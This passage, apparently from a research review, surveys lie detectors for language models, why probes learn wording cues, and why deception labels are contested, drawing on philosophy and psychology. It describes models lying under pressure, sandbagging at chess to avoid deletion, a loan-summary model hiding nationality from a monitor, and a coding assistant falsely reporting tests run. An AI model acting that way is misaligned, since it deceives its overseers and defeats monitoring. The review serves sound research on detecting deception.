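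### What wording alone can achieve

In the knowledge-report set, lying is also confounded with denying knowledge. For Llama, 125 of the 139 lies are denials of knowledge, compared with only 135 of the 2,000 honest replies. A rule that ignores activations and flags every denial would catch 90 per cent of the lies and pass 93 per cent of the honest replies, giving an AUROC of 0.916.

Al Zami and colleagues built a lie detector that was detecting the words "I don't know". They had models play some characters who deny knowledge they have and others who are honest, then used the difference between the two groups' average activations as a direction for lying. The detector's balanced accuracy on the set was 0.91, but it flagged 88 per cent of the lies, 95 per cent of the honest denials, and none of the honest replies that claimed knowledge.

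To see how much such scores mean, they also scored the replies along 1,000 random directions at the model's middle layer. About one in forty scored above 0.926, because the model represents denials and claims of knowledge so differently. The standard probe's score also varied widely by layer, from 0.109 at an early layer to 0.936 at the middle one with the same training recipe. Even at the middle layer, the probe flagged none of the 139 lies at the benchmark's threshold.

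They then kept only the replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer." This left 78 lies and 112 honest replies.

| Direction or probe, middle layer | AUROC on identical replies |
|---|---|
| Upper end of the range for random directions | 0.733 |
| Three directions from role-play | 0.712 to 0.721 |
| Probe trained on honest and deceptive instructions | 0.779 |
| Contrast between questions the model can answer and questions nobody can | 0.793 |

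Keeping the words the same removed most of the apparent success, but perhaps not all of it. The last two rows are above the random range, which fits the idea that the model represents whether it knows the answer. But the evidence is weak, because the lies and the honest denials still respond to different questions. The contrast in the last row also did better than random directions on Mistral and, narrowly, on Qwen, but not on Gemma, where only 34 lies were available.

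Detectors can identify lies from their wording in simpler settings too. Goyal and colleagues gave some of their detectors only an encoding of which tokens appeared in the question and the reply. These detectors still reached AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.91, depending on the model, on instructed lies about statements they had not seen in training. Detectors this small could hardly have distinguished true statements from false ones, so they must have relied mostly on how the models phrased their replies.

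Giving detectors more examples of one kind of lie can make them slightly worse at detecting others. In the same experiments, the detectors that read activations worked equally well on new kinds of lie with any number of training transcripts up to about 560. Beyond that, their scores on new kinds fell a little while their scores on the familiar kind kept rising. Goyal and colleagues think the extra examples made the detectors fit the details of one setting more closely.

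A more direct test is to run the detectors on honest text that resembles deception. *Position* (2026), a paper on standards of evidence in research on misaligned AI, describes such a test of probes published by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. A model gave sarcastic replies, played a game that called for only wrong answers, or repeated or translated a deceptive line from the prompt. It wasn't trying to mislead anyone, but the probes often flagged its replies as deceptive. Small choices in training also affect how well probes perform. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), the choice of instructions in the training prompts accounted for 70.6 per cent of the variation in performance.

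### Training on a model's own lies

Many of these probes learned from off-policy text, meaning text that the subject model had not written. Kirch and colleagues (2026), whom Al Zami and colleagues cite, found that probes trained on such text generalise less well. If that were the main problem, training on models' own lies should produce better detectors.

Hopkins and colleagues tested this with about 200,000 labelled examples from eight families of open-weight models, in 12 settings. Some settings reused scenes from the MASK benchmark, such as one in which a company representative has an incentive to hide the reason for a product recall. In others, the model agreed with a user's mistake or denied an ability it had. In one, it solved chess problems under threat of deletion if it played too well. In another, a few solved examples taught the model that a star marked the right answer. The researchers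 then starred a wrong answer, and counted the response as a lie if the model chose that answer and explained its choice without mentioning the star.

To label the examples, the researchers first picked out answers that changed under pressure. GPT-5 then reviewed these with full information about the setting and changed about 25 per cent of the labels. It changed 46 per cent for what the researchers call self-sycophancy, where a model judges a message differently because it appears to be the model's own. Some of the original labels were for random changes, because the first method counted it as sycophancy whenever a hint from the user moved a model's answer towards the user's view. GPT-5 agreed with a human annotator on 60 to 100 per cent of examples, depending on the category, but the annotator checked ten or fewer in each.

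For the detectors, they fine-tuned models from Google's Gemma 3 family to read a transcript and answer whether it contained a lie. They trained on half the kinds of lie, using about 5,000 examples per run, and tested on the other half. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the trained kinds but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on the new ones. Neither longer training nor a wider mix of examples closed the gap.

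Where detectors did transfer to new data, that data resembled their training data on the surface. A detector trained on models denying that they could handle ASCII text worked well on models pretending to be bad at chess, since both involve a claim of inability. Detectors trained on one form of sycophancy also worked on other forms. Detectors trained on factual lies failed on role-play, even though both datasets contain false statements made under pressure.

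Larger models did far better with no labelled examples. Qwen3 235B scored 0.98 to 0.99 when asked about the transcripts, and models generally did better when asked whether "the AI" had lied than whether they themselves had. A model that has seen no training examples can't have learned their confounders, so this is good evidence that a reader can recognise many of these lies from the text. The result is less impressive because the prompt openly tells the model to lie in some of the debate settings, and because the labels came from another language model that was also reading transcripts. Asking a model about the transcript also doesn't help with lies like those in the knowledge-report set, where nothing in the text reveals the lie.

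Hopkins and colleagues offer three explanations for the failure to transfer:

- **The model may not know why it answered as it did.** It may pick an option because of the star and then write its explanation from the content of the question. If the star has no influence on that later step, the model is inventing a reason rather than hiding one, and no amount of training can teach it to report a cause it has no access to.
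- **Some of the "lies" may be reflexes.** A stick insect misleads predators without planning to. In the same way, an unsure model may give in to a user because of how the question was framed, and a detector trained on such cases learns to spot agreement.
- **The setting may change what the model believes.** A model playing a company's representative may hold different beliefs for as long as it plays the part. Its answer then contradicts what it says elsewhere without being a lie, and the detector learns to notice the change of context.

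In each case the label "lie" covers replies that involve no dishonest state, so a classifier has little to learn except the form of the setting. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that these detectors learned surface cues, but weaker evidence that models have no general signal for lying. Hopkins and colleagues also trained their detectors to answer in text, and they say methods that read activations might do better.

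### Where the lie appears in the conversation

A detector's success can also depend on where in the conversation the false statement comes. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025), in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, turned 5,202 true and false statements into short conversations in which an assistant makes the statement. Probes trained on the bare statements worked well when the conversation ended with the statement. They did poorly when a little small talk followed it, even though the false statement was still in the text. Probes trained on one of the short conversation formats failed in the same way.

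The probes read only the activations at the last token, which may hold little trace of a falsehood once small talk has followed it. The researchers therefore ended every conversation with a fixed request to consider whether it contained truths or lies. This greatly improved transfer from short conversations to long ones. A request to count letters also helped, though less, so part of the gain came from giving every conversation the same ending.

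This failure is easier to repair than a learned confounder, because the information was still in the model and the probe was reading from the wrong place. The tests covered only two 8-billion-parameter models, and Ichmoukhamedov and Martens wrote the assistant's replies themselves. They also subtracted the average activations for each topic and format, which isn't possible for a single reply of unknown type.

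### Removing the cues from the training data

If detectors learn whatever accompanies lies, better training data should remove those correlations. Von Klinski and colleagues call for data in which truth no longer correlates with confounding concepts, and Hollinsworth and colleagues made the largest attempt to build such a dataset. Their dataset, FIBS, has 163,016 transcripts in 28 families. It contains equal numbers of lies and honest replies, and it controls for length and number of messages.

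Much of the labelled data is designed so that the words "yes" and "no" alone don't reveal whether a reply is honest. After the assistant gives an honest or dishonest answer, the user asks something like "Did you answer accurately?", and the assistant replies truthfully or falsely. "Yes" is honest after a true answer and a lie after a false one, and "no" is the reverse, so a probe has to relate the reply to what came before it. The researchers also mixed text by other authors into the families of examples that models had written, so that a probe could not use authorship as a clue.

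The most striking result involves two specially trained models that both deny having the same hidden goal, though only one has it and is therefore lying. Even after the chain of thought was removed, leaving transcripts with the same structure, a probe trained on FIBS distinguished the lies from the honest denials almost perfectly. Wording cannot explain this result, but the probe might be responding to how familiar the goal is to each model rather than to dishonesty, which would be a subtler confounder.

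FIBS also counts against the idea that detectors fail because of off-policy text, since most of the models tested had written none of the text in it. Ying and colleagues similarly found that a probe trained on all their kinds of example together did well on each kind, although its training then included every kind. But Hopkins and colleagues and Moustafa and colleagues had found no benefit from mixing kinds of lie, which suggests that variety helps only when it breaks the link between lies and their usual cues. Nobody can list every such cue in advance, so a probe that succeeds on FIBS may still fail on unfamiliar lies.

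### An argument from Tarski's theorem

Jansma (2026), in *Truth is not a direction*, argues that a perfect truth probe is impossible whatever its training data. The argument adapts a theorem by the logician Alfred Tarski, according to which no sufficiently expressive language can contain a complete definition of truth for its own sentences. Suppose a probe labels every English sentence TRUE or FALSE, and consider this one:

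*The truth probe's score for this sentence evaluates to FALSE.*

The sentence is true if the probe outputs FALSE and false if it outputs TRUE, so the probe is wrong either way. The same trick works against any probe that the language can describe, however complex.

Scoring truth from 0 to 1 resolves only some paradoxes. "This sentence is not true" can consistently have a score of ½, because its score *x* must equal 1 − *x*. But "This sentence has a truth score less than 0.5" has no consistent score if claims about scores must be simply true or false. Any score below 0.5 would make the sentence true, so its score should be 1, while any other score would make it false, so its score should be 0.

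The proof is sound, but it concerns truth, and most lie detectors are meant to detect whether a model believes what it says. Suppose a model states, "The detector will flag this statement." A correct detector flags the statement if the model believes it is false and passes it if the model believes it is true. Either verdict can be right, so there is no contradiction. Flagging the statement makes it true, but Hollinsworth and colleagues' definition allows a lie to be true. The paradox returns only if the model knows the verdict in advance. If it knows the detector will flag the statement, it believes what it is saying, so the flag is a mistake. If it knows the detector will pass the statement, it is lying, and the detector misses the lie.

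The theorem also doesn't limit how accurate a probe can be in practice. It guarantees a mistake on a sentence constructed to cause one, which is compatible with any error rate above zero on ordinary sentences. Jansma trained a small probe on Qwen3.5 4B to test the paradox, and its scores on the self-referring sentences were erratic. But it classified 94 per cent of 36 ordinary test sentences correctly, and its only errors there were in arithmetic, such as rejecting the claim that five times seven is thirty-five.

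## The case that the labels cannot yet be trusted

All the tests described so far compare a detector's output with labels that researchers assigned. Smith and colleagues, three researchers at Google DeepMind, argued in November 2025 that nobody can yet label strategic deception with confidence. If they are right, a detector's score on these tests doesn't show whether it can recognise strategic deception.

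A detector would be most useful against strategic deception, because developers have other ways to deal with simpler kinds. For example, a developer can measure how often a chatbot flatters its users, change the training and measure again. But a model that can tell when someone is testing it could mislead the testers by behaving well until the test ends. Good examples of strategic deception are also the hardest to find.

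Wrong labels can also make a worse detector score higher than a better one. Suppose a test set has 100 replies labelled as lies and 100 labelled as honest, and 15 labels in each group are wrong. A detector that flagged every real lie and nothing else would flag 85 replies in the first group and 15 in the second, for a balanced accuracy of 0.85. A detector that had learned whatever feature produced the labels could score 1.00.

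### How the MASK benchmark builds a label

Ren and colleagues designed MASK so that labels would not depend on anyone's overall impression of a transcript. Each of its 1,500 items has a proposition with one part left open, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. Labelling a reply takes four steps:

1. **Belief elicitation.** The researchers put their three neutral questions to the model, plus two indirect ones if the proposition is a yes-or-no matter. A model that gives inconsistent answers has "no belief", and nothing it says about the proposition can count as a lie.
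2. **Pressure.** In a separate conversation, a prompt written by a person gives the model a reason to say something false, for example in a press statement.
3. **Extraction.** Another language model reads each reply and records which value it commits to. A phrase such as "some people say" commits to nothing, so the reply counts as evasive.
4. **Comparison.** A program compares the value given under pressure with the value given in neutral conditions. If they differ, the reply counts as a lie.

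Suppose a model gives the poverty rate as 11.4 per cent when asked neutrally and as 4 per cent in a campaign speech. The speech counts as a lie, regardless of the true rate.

Ren and colleagues define a lie as a statement that the speaker disbelieves and wants someone else to believe, but their procedure doesn't check for that intention. Instead, they chose situations in which a false statement could plausibly mislead someone. They left out obvious fiction and prompts with new "evidence" that might change the model's belief.

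Researchers checked the labels in two ways. They did the language model's part of the labelling by hand for 150 examples, and their results agreed with the automatic labels 86.4 per cent of the time. This measures how accurately the automatic procedure classifies replies, not whether a contradiction between two replies is a lie. They also asked GPT-4o a follow-up question meant to take it out of its role, and its admissions and denials of lying matched the labels in 83.6 per cent of cases. This is better evidence that GPT-4o could tell its statement was false. But it may only have been playing a part, in which case it could admit that the statement was false without having tried to deceive anyone.

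Smith and colleagues found an item where the label looks wrong for a simpler reason. The model plays an assistant at a church that has rodents, and a visitor asks whether the staff know of any. The proposition being tested is that the staff do know of rodents. The model says yes, but it plays down the problem and invents reassuring details, such as that the rodents stay completely away from the sanctuary. The reply is labelled honest because its "yes" matches the fact in the prompt, even though the model misleads the visitor about how bad the problem is, which the proposition doesn't cover.

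Smith and colleagues also had a language model judge whole transcripts. It often found lies in replies that MASK labels honest, and the researchers frequently agreed with it when they read the transcripts themselves. But if such a judge's verdicts became the labels, it would get a perfect score by definition, so comparing it with a probe would be unfair. The labels that GPT-5 reviewed for Hopkins and colleagues have a similar drawback.

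Errors of this kind matter less when researchers use MASK for its original purpose, comparing how often different models lie, because a difference between two models can still show up if the errors affect both about equally. Testing a detector is more demanding because each of its classifications must be checked against a correct label.

### Reflexes, habits and plans

Smith and colleagues explain what they want labels for by adapting a scale of animal deception that Mitchell and Thompson introduced in 1986. They merge inborn and learned responses into one level because language models have no clear counterpart to that distinction.

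| Level | In animals and people | In AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Passive: the deceiver can't stop sending a misleading signal | A stick insect looks like a twig | An image generator makes pictures that a second network can't tell from real ones |
| Conditioned: a cue triggers a misleading response | A dog whines at the door, and its owner wrongly thinks it needs the toilet | A model trained to give wrong answers to users called Alice |
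| Complex: the deceiver acts because of what someone else will believe | A poker player bluffs so that an opponent will fold | A model does badly on a test because it reasons that this will get it released |

Calling a model's reply strategic deception is partly a claim that the model would have acted differently if its audience had believed something else, and a single transcript rarely shows that. A good poker player, for example, stops bluffing against someone who never folds. But a dog that whines to be let into the garden may have learned only that whining works, without any idea of what its owner believes. If it whines just as much when the owner is clearly sceptical, it is probably acting out of habit.

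### A reflex or a strategy

Smith and colleagues apply this distinction to a model that Farquhar and colleagues trained in 2025 to assess loan applications. The model summarises an application, and a second copy reads the summary and decides. Training rewarded the pair for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any summary that mentioned nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from the other countries more critically, which avoided the penalty and still let the second copy work out whom to turn down.

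Training could have produced the summaries without any plan, even though they look like a code between accomplices. The model may have learned a habit of writing harshly about some applicants, with no awareness of why. Smith and colleagues think this is more likely because the training task was so narrow. If the summaries were only a habit but a test set labelled them as strategic deception, a detector that correctly ignored them would be marked wrong.

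More experiments could help settle the matter. Researchers could, for example, tell the model that no monitor will read its summary and see whether it starts to mention nationality. But they would need a separate investigation like this for each behaviour they wanted to label.

### Playing a part or deceiving someone

In one MASK item, the model plays a secret service agent guarding classified documents under the White House. There has been an incident that nobody else knows about, and the President asks whether the documents are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro replies that they are, which contradicts the facts in its prompt, so the reply counts as a lie.

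The reply also describes the agent's rigid posture, steady voice and unblinking gaze, as a novel might. Smith and colleagues take this as a sign that Gemini was writing fiction, in which case a character's lie would not be a lie by Gemini. They also asked several models directly whether MASK's prompts were plausible as real instructions. The larger and newer models mostly answered that they were not, although the question may have drawn attention to how artificial the prompts were.

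A model can also say something false because it is trying to follow instructions. In an early version of Liars' Bench, a user who claimed to be making a biological weapon asked a multiple-choice question about a virus. The user said a correct answer would make the weapon work and a wrong one would keep it from working, and demanded a single letter in reply. A wrong answer from a model that knew the right one counted as deception.

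Smith and colleagues found that Gemma 3 27B, when told to answer with a single letter, often gave a wrong one and then explained that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan. A model trying to deceive the user would be unlikely to reveal this. They suggest that Gemma had conflicting tendencies to refuse and to follow the single-letter instruction, although it may have been trying to deceive and been unable to leave out the explanation. The benchmark's creators have since made the prompts less heavy-handed.

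### A lie or a changed belief

MASK and similar tests establish a model's belief in one conversation and assume it still holds in another. Smith and colleagues tested this assumption by telling Gemini in its instructions that it was Qwen, a model from a different developer. Gemini then said it was Qwen. Since it normally says it is Gemini, simply comparing the two answers would count this as a lie.

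When Gemini was playing a MASK character, telling it that it could stop role-playing almost always made it identify itself as Gemini again. This rarely worked when its instructions said it was Qwen. Only strong evidence, or prompts like those used to get around a model's safeguards, changed its answer. But when the instructions told it to *pretend* to be Qwen, it readily identified itself as Gemini again. Smith and colleagues concluded that telling Gemini it was Qwen had probably changed what it believed about itself, which would make its answer an honest mistake.

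The evidence fits that conclusion but doesn't prove it, because a model determined to lie would also keep giving the same answer. In neutral conditions, researchers can find out what a model believes by asking the same question in several ways. But if the model may be keeping up a lie, its answers aren't reliable evidence of what it believes, so researchers have to infer the belief from other conversations and assume it didn't change.

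Researchers can infer an animal's beliefs from its actions because they have a good idea of what it wants. A dog that runs to an empty bowl presumably wants food and thinks the bowl has some. But researchers are unsure of both a language model's goals and its beliefs. In a simple conversation, the model only makes statements, so they have no other behaviour to compare with what it says.

### Five ways around the problem

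Smith and colleagues considered five workarounds and concluded that each is useful but none is enough alone.

The simplest approach is to ignore intent and label a statement by whether the model believes it is false. Researchers then don't have to show that the model had a plan, and they can collect many more examples. The resulting detector might also help catch strategic deception, if someone questioned the model about its conduct and ran the detector on its answers. But researchers still have to know what the model believes. A model trained to give a wrong answer after a trigger may know that the answer is wrong, or it may have learned that the trigger changes which answer is right. It is also unclear whether lines spoken by a fictional character should count as false.

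Labels based on belief alone also cover statements that few people would call lies. EleutherAI, a research group that entered a lie-detection contest in July 2026, points to a Liars' Bench reply in which the model says that Ankara is in Turkey, announces that it will now give a deceptive answer, and then places Ankara in Luxembourg. The reply counts as a lie even though it gives the truth first. The same rule would count "Great weather today" as a lie if someone said it in heavy rain.

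Another workaround is to take labels from the chain of thought. If a model writes that it intends to mislead someone, the label is usually clear. As of November 2025, the most sophisticated examples of deception that Smith and colleagues knew of all involved such written reasoning. However, this method labels deception as honest whenever the model doesn't write it down. The written plan also becomes a confounder, because a detector can learn to recognise talk of deceiving. Hollinsworth and colleagues hid the chain of thought from the detector in one test. This removes the words, but the labelled lies still come only from models that write down their plans. Future models may plan without writing, write in code, or reason in activations instead of words.

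Researchers can also build model organisms by training a model to hold a particular belief and then to lie about it. One method trains the model on many invented documents that treat a claim as fact. Smith and colleagues cite work showing that this sometimes fails to implant the belief, especially if the claim is implausible. Checking whether the training worked requires the same tests of belief as for any other model. Cooney and colleagues tried to address this difficulty by using the chains of thought of 13 model organisms to verify their hidden beliefs. Smith and colleagues see more promise in beliefs that affect other behaviour. For example, a model trained to conceal the user's gender may still give advice that depends on it.

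Researchers could also study models that run software as part of their work, since their actions may contradict what they say. A coding assistant might say it ran a test when the log shows it didn't. Smith and colleagues are optimistic about this approach, but misleading reports also have more innocent explanations in ordinary work. Smith and colleagues thought it quite possible that models did not yet deceive anyone strategically in such settings. Hollinsworth and colleagues mention more recent incidents that make this harder to defend, although researchers would still need to investigate why the model acted as it did in each one. EleutherAI adds that in long tasks a model can mislead people through omissions or slanted reporting, without making a false claim that researchers could compare with its beliefs.

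Finally, detectors trained on simple lies may also work on strategic ones. Simple methods have sometimes worked surprisingly well on language models. In 2024, Anthropic found that basic probes could detect when models trained to misbehave after a trigger were about to misbehave, but left open whether this would work for deception that arose naturally. Smith and colleagues accept that detectors may generalise this way, but object that nobody can currently confirm it, and that a developer would want confirmation before pausing a model's release because of a detector's score.

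### How far the replies go

One reply is that researchers in other sciences test their instruments without labels they know to be correct. Biologists, for example, study deception in ravens and apes, although they can't ask the animals what they intended. Smith and colleagues partly share this optimism, and think strategic deception can be identified in intelligent animals and, in principle, in AI systems.

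They also propose a way to test a detector without labelling individual lies. Two equally skilled models play a game that rewards well-timed lying, so each should win about half the time. One player then gets the detector. If that player wins 240 of the next 400 games, the detector is almost certainly helping, because a player without it would win about 200 and rarely more than 220.

This answers the objection that testing a detector requires a label for every reply, but other problems remain. In a game where one side has to lie to win, a detector could succeed by identifying which side a player is on. Researchers would have to test it on other games to rule this out. Smith and colleagues also found that models may struggle to lie well in games unless they can reason privately, and an opponent who could read that reasoning would have little need for a detector. Success in a game would still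 be only indirect evidence that the detector could catch a model that deceives its developers for its own reasons.

Another reply is that a detector can be useful even if its scores only correlate with misbehaviour. *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector* (Angelou and Smith, 2025) argues that researchers first need to understand how a description such as "deceptive" relates to the mechanisms inside a model. A reader commenting on the post predicted that many "halfway solutions" would have "huge practical value" without that understanding. One author accepted that a probe for one particular kind of bad behaviour might not need such a theory, but pointed out that even a simple probe needs a definition of its target, and that a definition of lying has to refer to beliefs.

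This reply works well where people can check the detector's results independently. If a developer uses a detector to choose which transcripts staff read, and they find more misconduct in those than in a random sample, the detector is useful whatever it responds to. The reply is much weaker for strategic deception, because a reviewer who finds nothing can't tell a false alarm from a well-hidden lie. It is weaker still if a low score has to serve as evidence that a model is honest. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, argues that without reliable detection, developers can't trust evaluations to show how a model is really disposed to behave. A detector shown to work only on lies people could already catch doesn't provide that reliability.

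The most convincing reply is that falsehood is easier to label than intent. Smith and colleagues agree that establishing what a model believes is fairly straightforward when it has no reason to lie. Ren and colleagues found that larger models pass their consistency checks more often, so labels based on belief may become more reliable as models improve. If a model contradicts itself about a plain fact, and the prompt gave it no reason to change its mind, that is good evidence that it said something it believed to be false. The difficult cases are role-play, claims about the model itself, and deception without a false statement.

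Even when researchers have established exactly which questions a model can answer, a detector can pass the test without detecting lies. EleutherAI asked Gemma 3 27B several hundred trivia questions, five times each. The researchers kept 60 that it always answered correctly and 60 that it always got wrong, then paired each question with the same reply, an apology for not knowing the answer. The reply was false for the first 60 and true for the rest.

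Three judges, all from different model families, reached AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.76, although every reply was identical. A simple check of whether Qwen 3.5 9B could answer the question itself did better, at about 0.82. Language models learn from much of the same text, so they can often answer the same questions. The judges had apparently used their own knowledge to guess what Gemma knew. They could not have detected a decision to lie, because Gemma had not written any of the replies.

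## What people and AI developers count as dishonest

The fourth view is that "dishonest" has no settled meaning, whereas the first three rest on the assumption that it does. Saying something false, contradicting one's own beliefs and trying to mislead someone usually occur together, but not always. When only some of them occur, people who agree on all the facts may still disagree about whether anyone lied. A classifier trained on labelled examples then learns what one group of labellers counted as dishonest.

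This problem is separate from the one Smith and colleagues raised. Two labellers could know everything about a model's beliefs and intentions and still label its reply differently, without either making a mistake.

Philosophers have argued over the definition of lying since Augustine wrote about it in 395. In *What does it take to tell a lie?*, Viebahn surveys the current debate. Most participants agree that people lie only if they assert something they believe is false, and most separate lying from misleading. In a standard example, a dying woman asks a doctor whether her son is well. The doctor saw him in good health yesterday but knows he has since died. "He's fine" would be a lie. "I saw him yesterday and he was fine" would mislead her just as badly, but most philosophers say it is not a lie.

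Philosophers disagree about whether a lie must be false, whether the speaker must say it outright, and whether the speaker must mean to deceive. Most want a definition that fits the everyday use of the word, so they have turned to experiments on how ordinary people judge particular cases.

### Whether a lie has to be false

Philosophers disagree about whether a true statement can be a lie. Thomas Carson describes an angler whose line has crossed with a friend's. The angler wrongly believes that he caught the smaller of two fish, but he tells his father that he caught a very large one. Carson thinks he only attempted to lie, because what he said was true. Andreas Stokke describes a man living at a time when people believed that wet dirt produces rats. The man wants his friend to fail an exam, so he tells him that rats come from other rats. Stokke counts this as a lie, although it is true.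 Viebahn agrees with Stokke and thinks most philosophers do too.

In *The Truth about Lying* (2015), Turri and Turri asked ordinary people whether someone lies if he says something he believes is false but it turns out to be true. In their story, federal agents ask Jacob where his friend Mary is. Jacob thinks she is at her brother's house, so he says she is at the grocery store, and she happens to be there. When asked only whether Jacob had lied or told the truth, 78.3 per cent of the people who read this version said he had lied. But when readers in another experiment had to choose between "He tried to lie and actually did lie" and "He tried to lie but only thinks he lied", only 10 per cent chose the first.

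Turri and Turri concluded that a lie has to be false. They thought the simple question had produced a misleadingly high figure because people answered from Jacob's perspective, or wanted to express disapproval and had no other way to do it.

Other researchers suspected that the new answer options were the problem. If a lie only requires disbelief, then anyone who thinks they have lied has lied, and the second option makes little sense. Readers might have taken it to mean that Jacob had failed to say something false. Wiegmann and colleagues tested this in 2016 by adding to both options that the statement turned out to be true, and 81 per cent then said that Jacob had lied. They also tried a similar pair of options on a story about a man who fails to keep a promise. Most people chose the option that he "failed to make a promise", which is plainly wrong and suggests that the format confuses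 people.

Later experiments used a story about Karen, who tells a neighbour that her children did not swim in his pool. She believes they did, but she is wrong. Of 266 people who chose "Karen thinks she lied but did not actually lie", 154 then classified their own answer as meaning that she did lie. When both options stated that her claim was true, 123 out of 150 people said she had lied.

The evidence therefore favours a definition based on belief, at least for English speakers. But a change in the answer options cut the share of people who saw a lie in the same story from 78 to 10 per cent. Anyone who hires people to label replies could shift the labels just as much, without noticing, by how they write the question.

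### Whether the speaker has to say it outright

Kevin finds an empty cigarette packet in the bin and confronts his wife, Sally, who smokes in secret. She answers, "Evelyn was here yesterday, and she is a smoker." Both statements are true, but they imply that the packet is Evelyn's, when it is Sally's. Philosophers call this kind of implied message an implicature. Many of their definitions of lying require the speaker to *say* something they believe is false, so under those definitions Sally misleads Kevin without lying.

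Wiegmann, Willemsen and Meibauer (2022), in *Lying, Deceptive Implicatures, and Commitment*, tested 14 stories of this kind. They analysed answers from 371 people, of whom 185 read the misleading versions. The others read versions in which the speaker either stated the falsehood outright or told the whole truth. Readers rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that the speaker had lied. The table gives six of the misleading statements, and its last column shows how far 92 of the readers agreed that the statement was factually false.

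| Statement | What the speaker knew | "Lied" | "Factually false" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I own one car" (a hotel manager, refusing to lend it) | He owns four | 6.51 | 5.84 |
| "Evelyn was here yesterday, and she is a smoker" | The cigarettes were Sally's own | 5.18 | 1.70 |
| "I saw Ben kissing a woman" | The woman was Ben's wife | 5.05 | 2.11 |
| "Paul has been sick for two weeks" (asked if she had met him) | She met him that morning | 4.46 | 1.62 |
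| "I came home, did my homework, and I played some Xbox" | He played first | 4.21 | 3.59 |
| "I believe that he has a girlfriend" | The speaker was certain of it | 3.14 | 2.83 |

Ten of the 14 statements scored significantly above the midpoint of 4, three did not differ significantly from it, and only the one about the girlfriend fell clearly below. Readers mostly accepted that Sally had said nothing false, yet on average they agreed that she had lied. The outright versions always scored higher, near the top of the scale, so people do distinguish the two kinds of deceit, but they draw the boundary of lying in a different place from most philosophers.

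The ratings for lying depended most on how far readers thought the speaker had committed to the hidden claim. Across the 14 statements, average ratings for lying had a correlation of 0.87 with those for commitment and 0.46 with those for factual falsity. Viebahn has proposed a definition along these lines, in which a speaker is committed to a claim if they cannot consistently dismiss a demand to defend it. The doctor can dismiss such a demand by replying, "I only claimed that I saw him yesterday." A gardener with a bad crop who boasts of having tomatoes coming out of her ears can hardly reply that she claimed only what she literally said, so her boast counts as a lie about the crop. Jessica Pepp objects that some people who merely mislead seem to be committed in the same way.

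An earlier experiment, Weissman and Terkourafi's *Are false implicatures lies?* (2018), suggested the opposite. It used 15 short dialogues, each in a truthful, a misleading and an outright false version. In one, Alex reports that Sarah "picked up a hammer and broke a statue". In the misleading version, Sarah did pick up a hammer, but broke the statue by kicking it over. Sixty people took part, with 20 seeing each version of each dialogue. Excluding one dialogue that relied on irony, the average lie rating was 1.41 for the truthful versions, 3.01 for the misleading ones and 6.18 for the outright lies. Participants treated only three of the misleading statements much like lies.

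In *Lying with deceptive implicatures?* (2023), an experiment with 222 people, Wiegmann identified one reason for the conflict. Weissman and Terkourafi had not always made it clear that the speaker wanted the listener to draw the false conclusion. When Wiegmann spelled this out, ratings rose for all 15 dialogues, and nine ended clearly above the midpoint.

Transcripts seldom show what a model was trying to achieve, which can affect how annotators label its replies. They may well label a true but slanted reply as a lie if they read a plan to mislead in the chain of thought, but accept it as honest if they see only the reply.

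People can also lie without making a statement. In *Can a Question Be a Lie?*, Viebahn, Wiegmann and colleagues described speakers who used questions to plant false beliefs. Anna, for example, texts a classmate, "Have you revised for the maths exam tomorrow?" when there is no exam. Of the 123 people who answered yes or no to whether the speaker had lied, between 85 and 97 per cent said yes, depending on the question. Another group, who could also say whether the speaker had misled or deceived the listener, gave much the same verdicts on lying. Stokke, by contrast, holds that questions cannot be lies because they don't say anything. Collections of true and false statements contain no such questions, so a detector trained on them has had no chance to learn that Anna's question counts as a lie.

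### Whether the speaker has to mean to deceive

For a long time most philosophers thought lying required an intention to deceive. Carson challenged this in 2006 with bald-faced lies, which both speaker and listener know to be false. In one of his cases, a dean has conclusive evidence that a student cheated, but punishes only students who confess. The student says, "I did not cheat in the exam." He seems to be lying, but he can't hope to deceive the dean.

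There are two main replies to this. Ishani Maitra argues that the student only acts as if he were making an assertion, and so doesn't lie. Jennifer Lackey accepts that he lies but argues that he is still deceptive, because he withholds the confession the dean needs. Viebahn answers Maitra that the dean could sensibly ask, "Are you sure you didn't cheat?", which is how people respond to real assertions. He answers Lackey that the usual definitions require trying to make someone believe something false, which is different from concealing something.

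Almost everyone in experiments judges bald-faced lies to be lies. Two later studies found that participants thought the speakers did intend to deceive, so these judgements don't prove that people count statements as lies without that intention. The clearest evidence so far that they do comes from a story in which Pinocchio is hiding a murderer who can hear him talk to the police. Pinocchio tells the police that the man isn't in his house, knowing that his nose will grow and that they understand what this means. Most people said that Pinocchio was lying but did not intend to deceive the police. One fairy-tale case is a narrow basis for a general conclusion, and Viebahn himself says that the finding still has to be shown to be robust.

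Whether a lie requires an intent to deceive affects how AI data is labelled. The Liars' Bench reply that announced a deceptive answer and then placed Ankara in Luxembourg is much like a bald-faced lie, since no reader could be fooled. It counts as a lie if the speaker only has to disbelieve what they say, but not if they must also intend to deceive.

### Differences between ages, languages and cultures

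Linda Coleman and Paul Kay proposed in 1981 that "lie" has no strict definition, and that people instead compare a statement with a typical lie, which is false, is believed to be false by the speaker, and is meant to deceive. A statement with all three features is a clear lie, and one with only one or two is a lie to a lesser degree. In one of their stories, Katerina pretends to be ill to avoid an arithmetic test and then turns out to have measles. Fifty out of 68 people still called her claim a lie. Overall, the speaker's belief mattered most, followed by the intention to deceive and then actual falsity. If they are right, labelling every reply in a collection as either a lie or honest imposes a cut-off that the word itself doesn't have.

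What matters most in judging whether a statement is a lie changes with age. In 1990, Strichartz and Burton showed puppet plays to children and adults. Children in preschool and the first year of school considered only whether the statement was true, while adults relied mainly on what the speaker believed.

What counts as a lie may also differ between cultures. Weissman and Terkourafi describe research by Eve Danziger in which Mopan Maya participants in Central America treated an accidental false claim as a lie and American participants did not. In another study they describe, English speakers regarded some remarks as deceptive and as lies, while Spanish speakers in eastern Ecuador regarded the same remarks as polite. Adha, in a doctoral dissertation, used Coleman and Kay's method with Indonesian, Chinese, Hungarian and Russian respondents. The Indonesian and Chinese groups judged by whether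 the statement was false and disregarded what the speaker believed.

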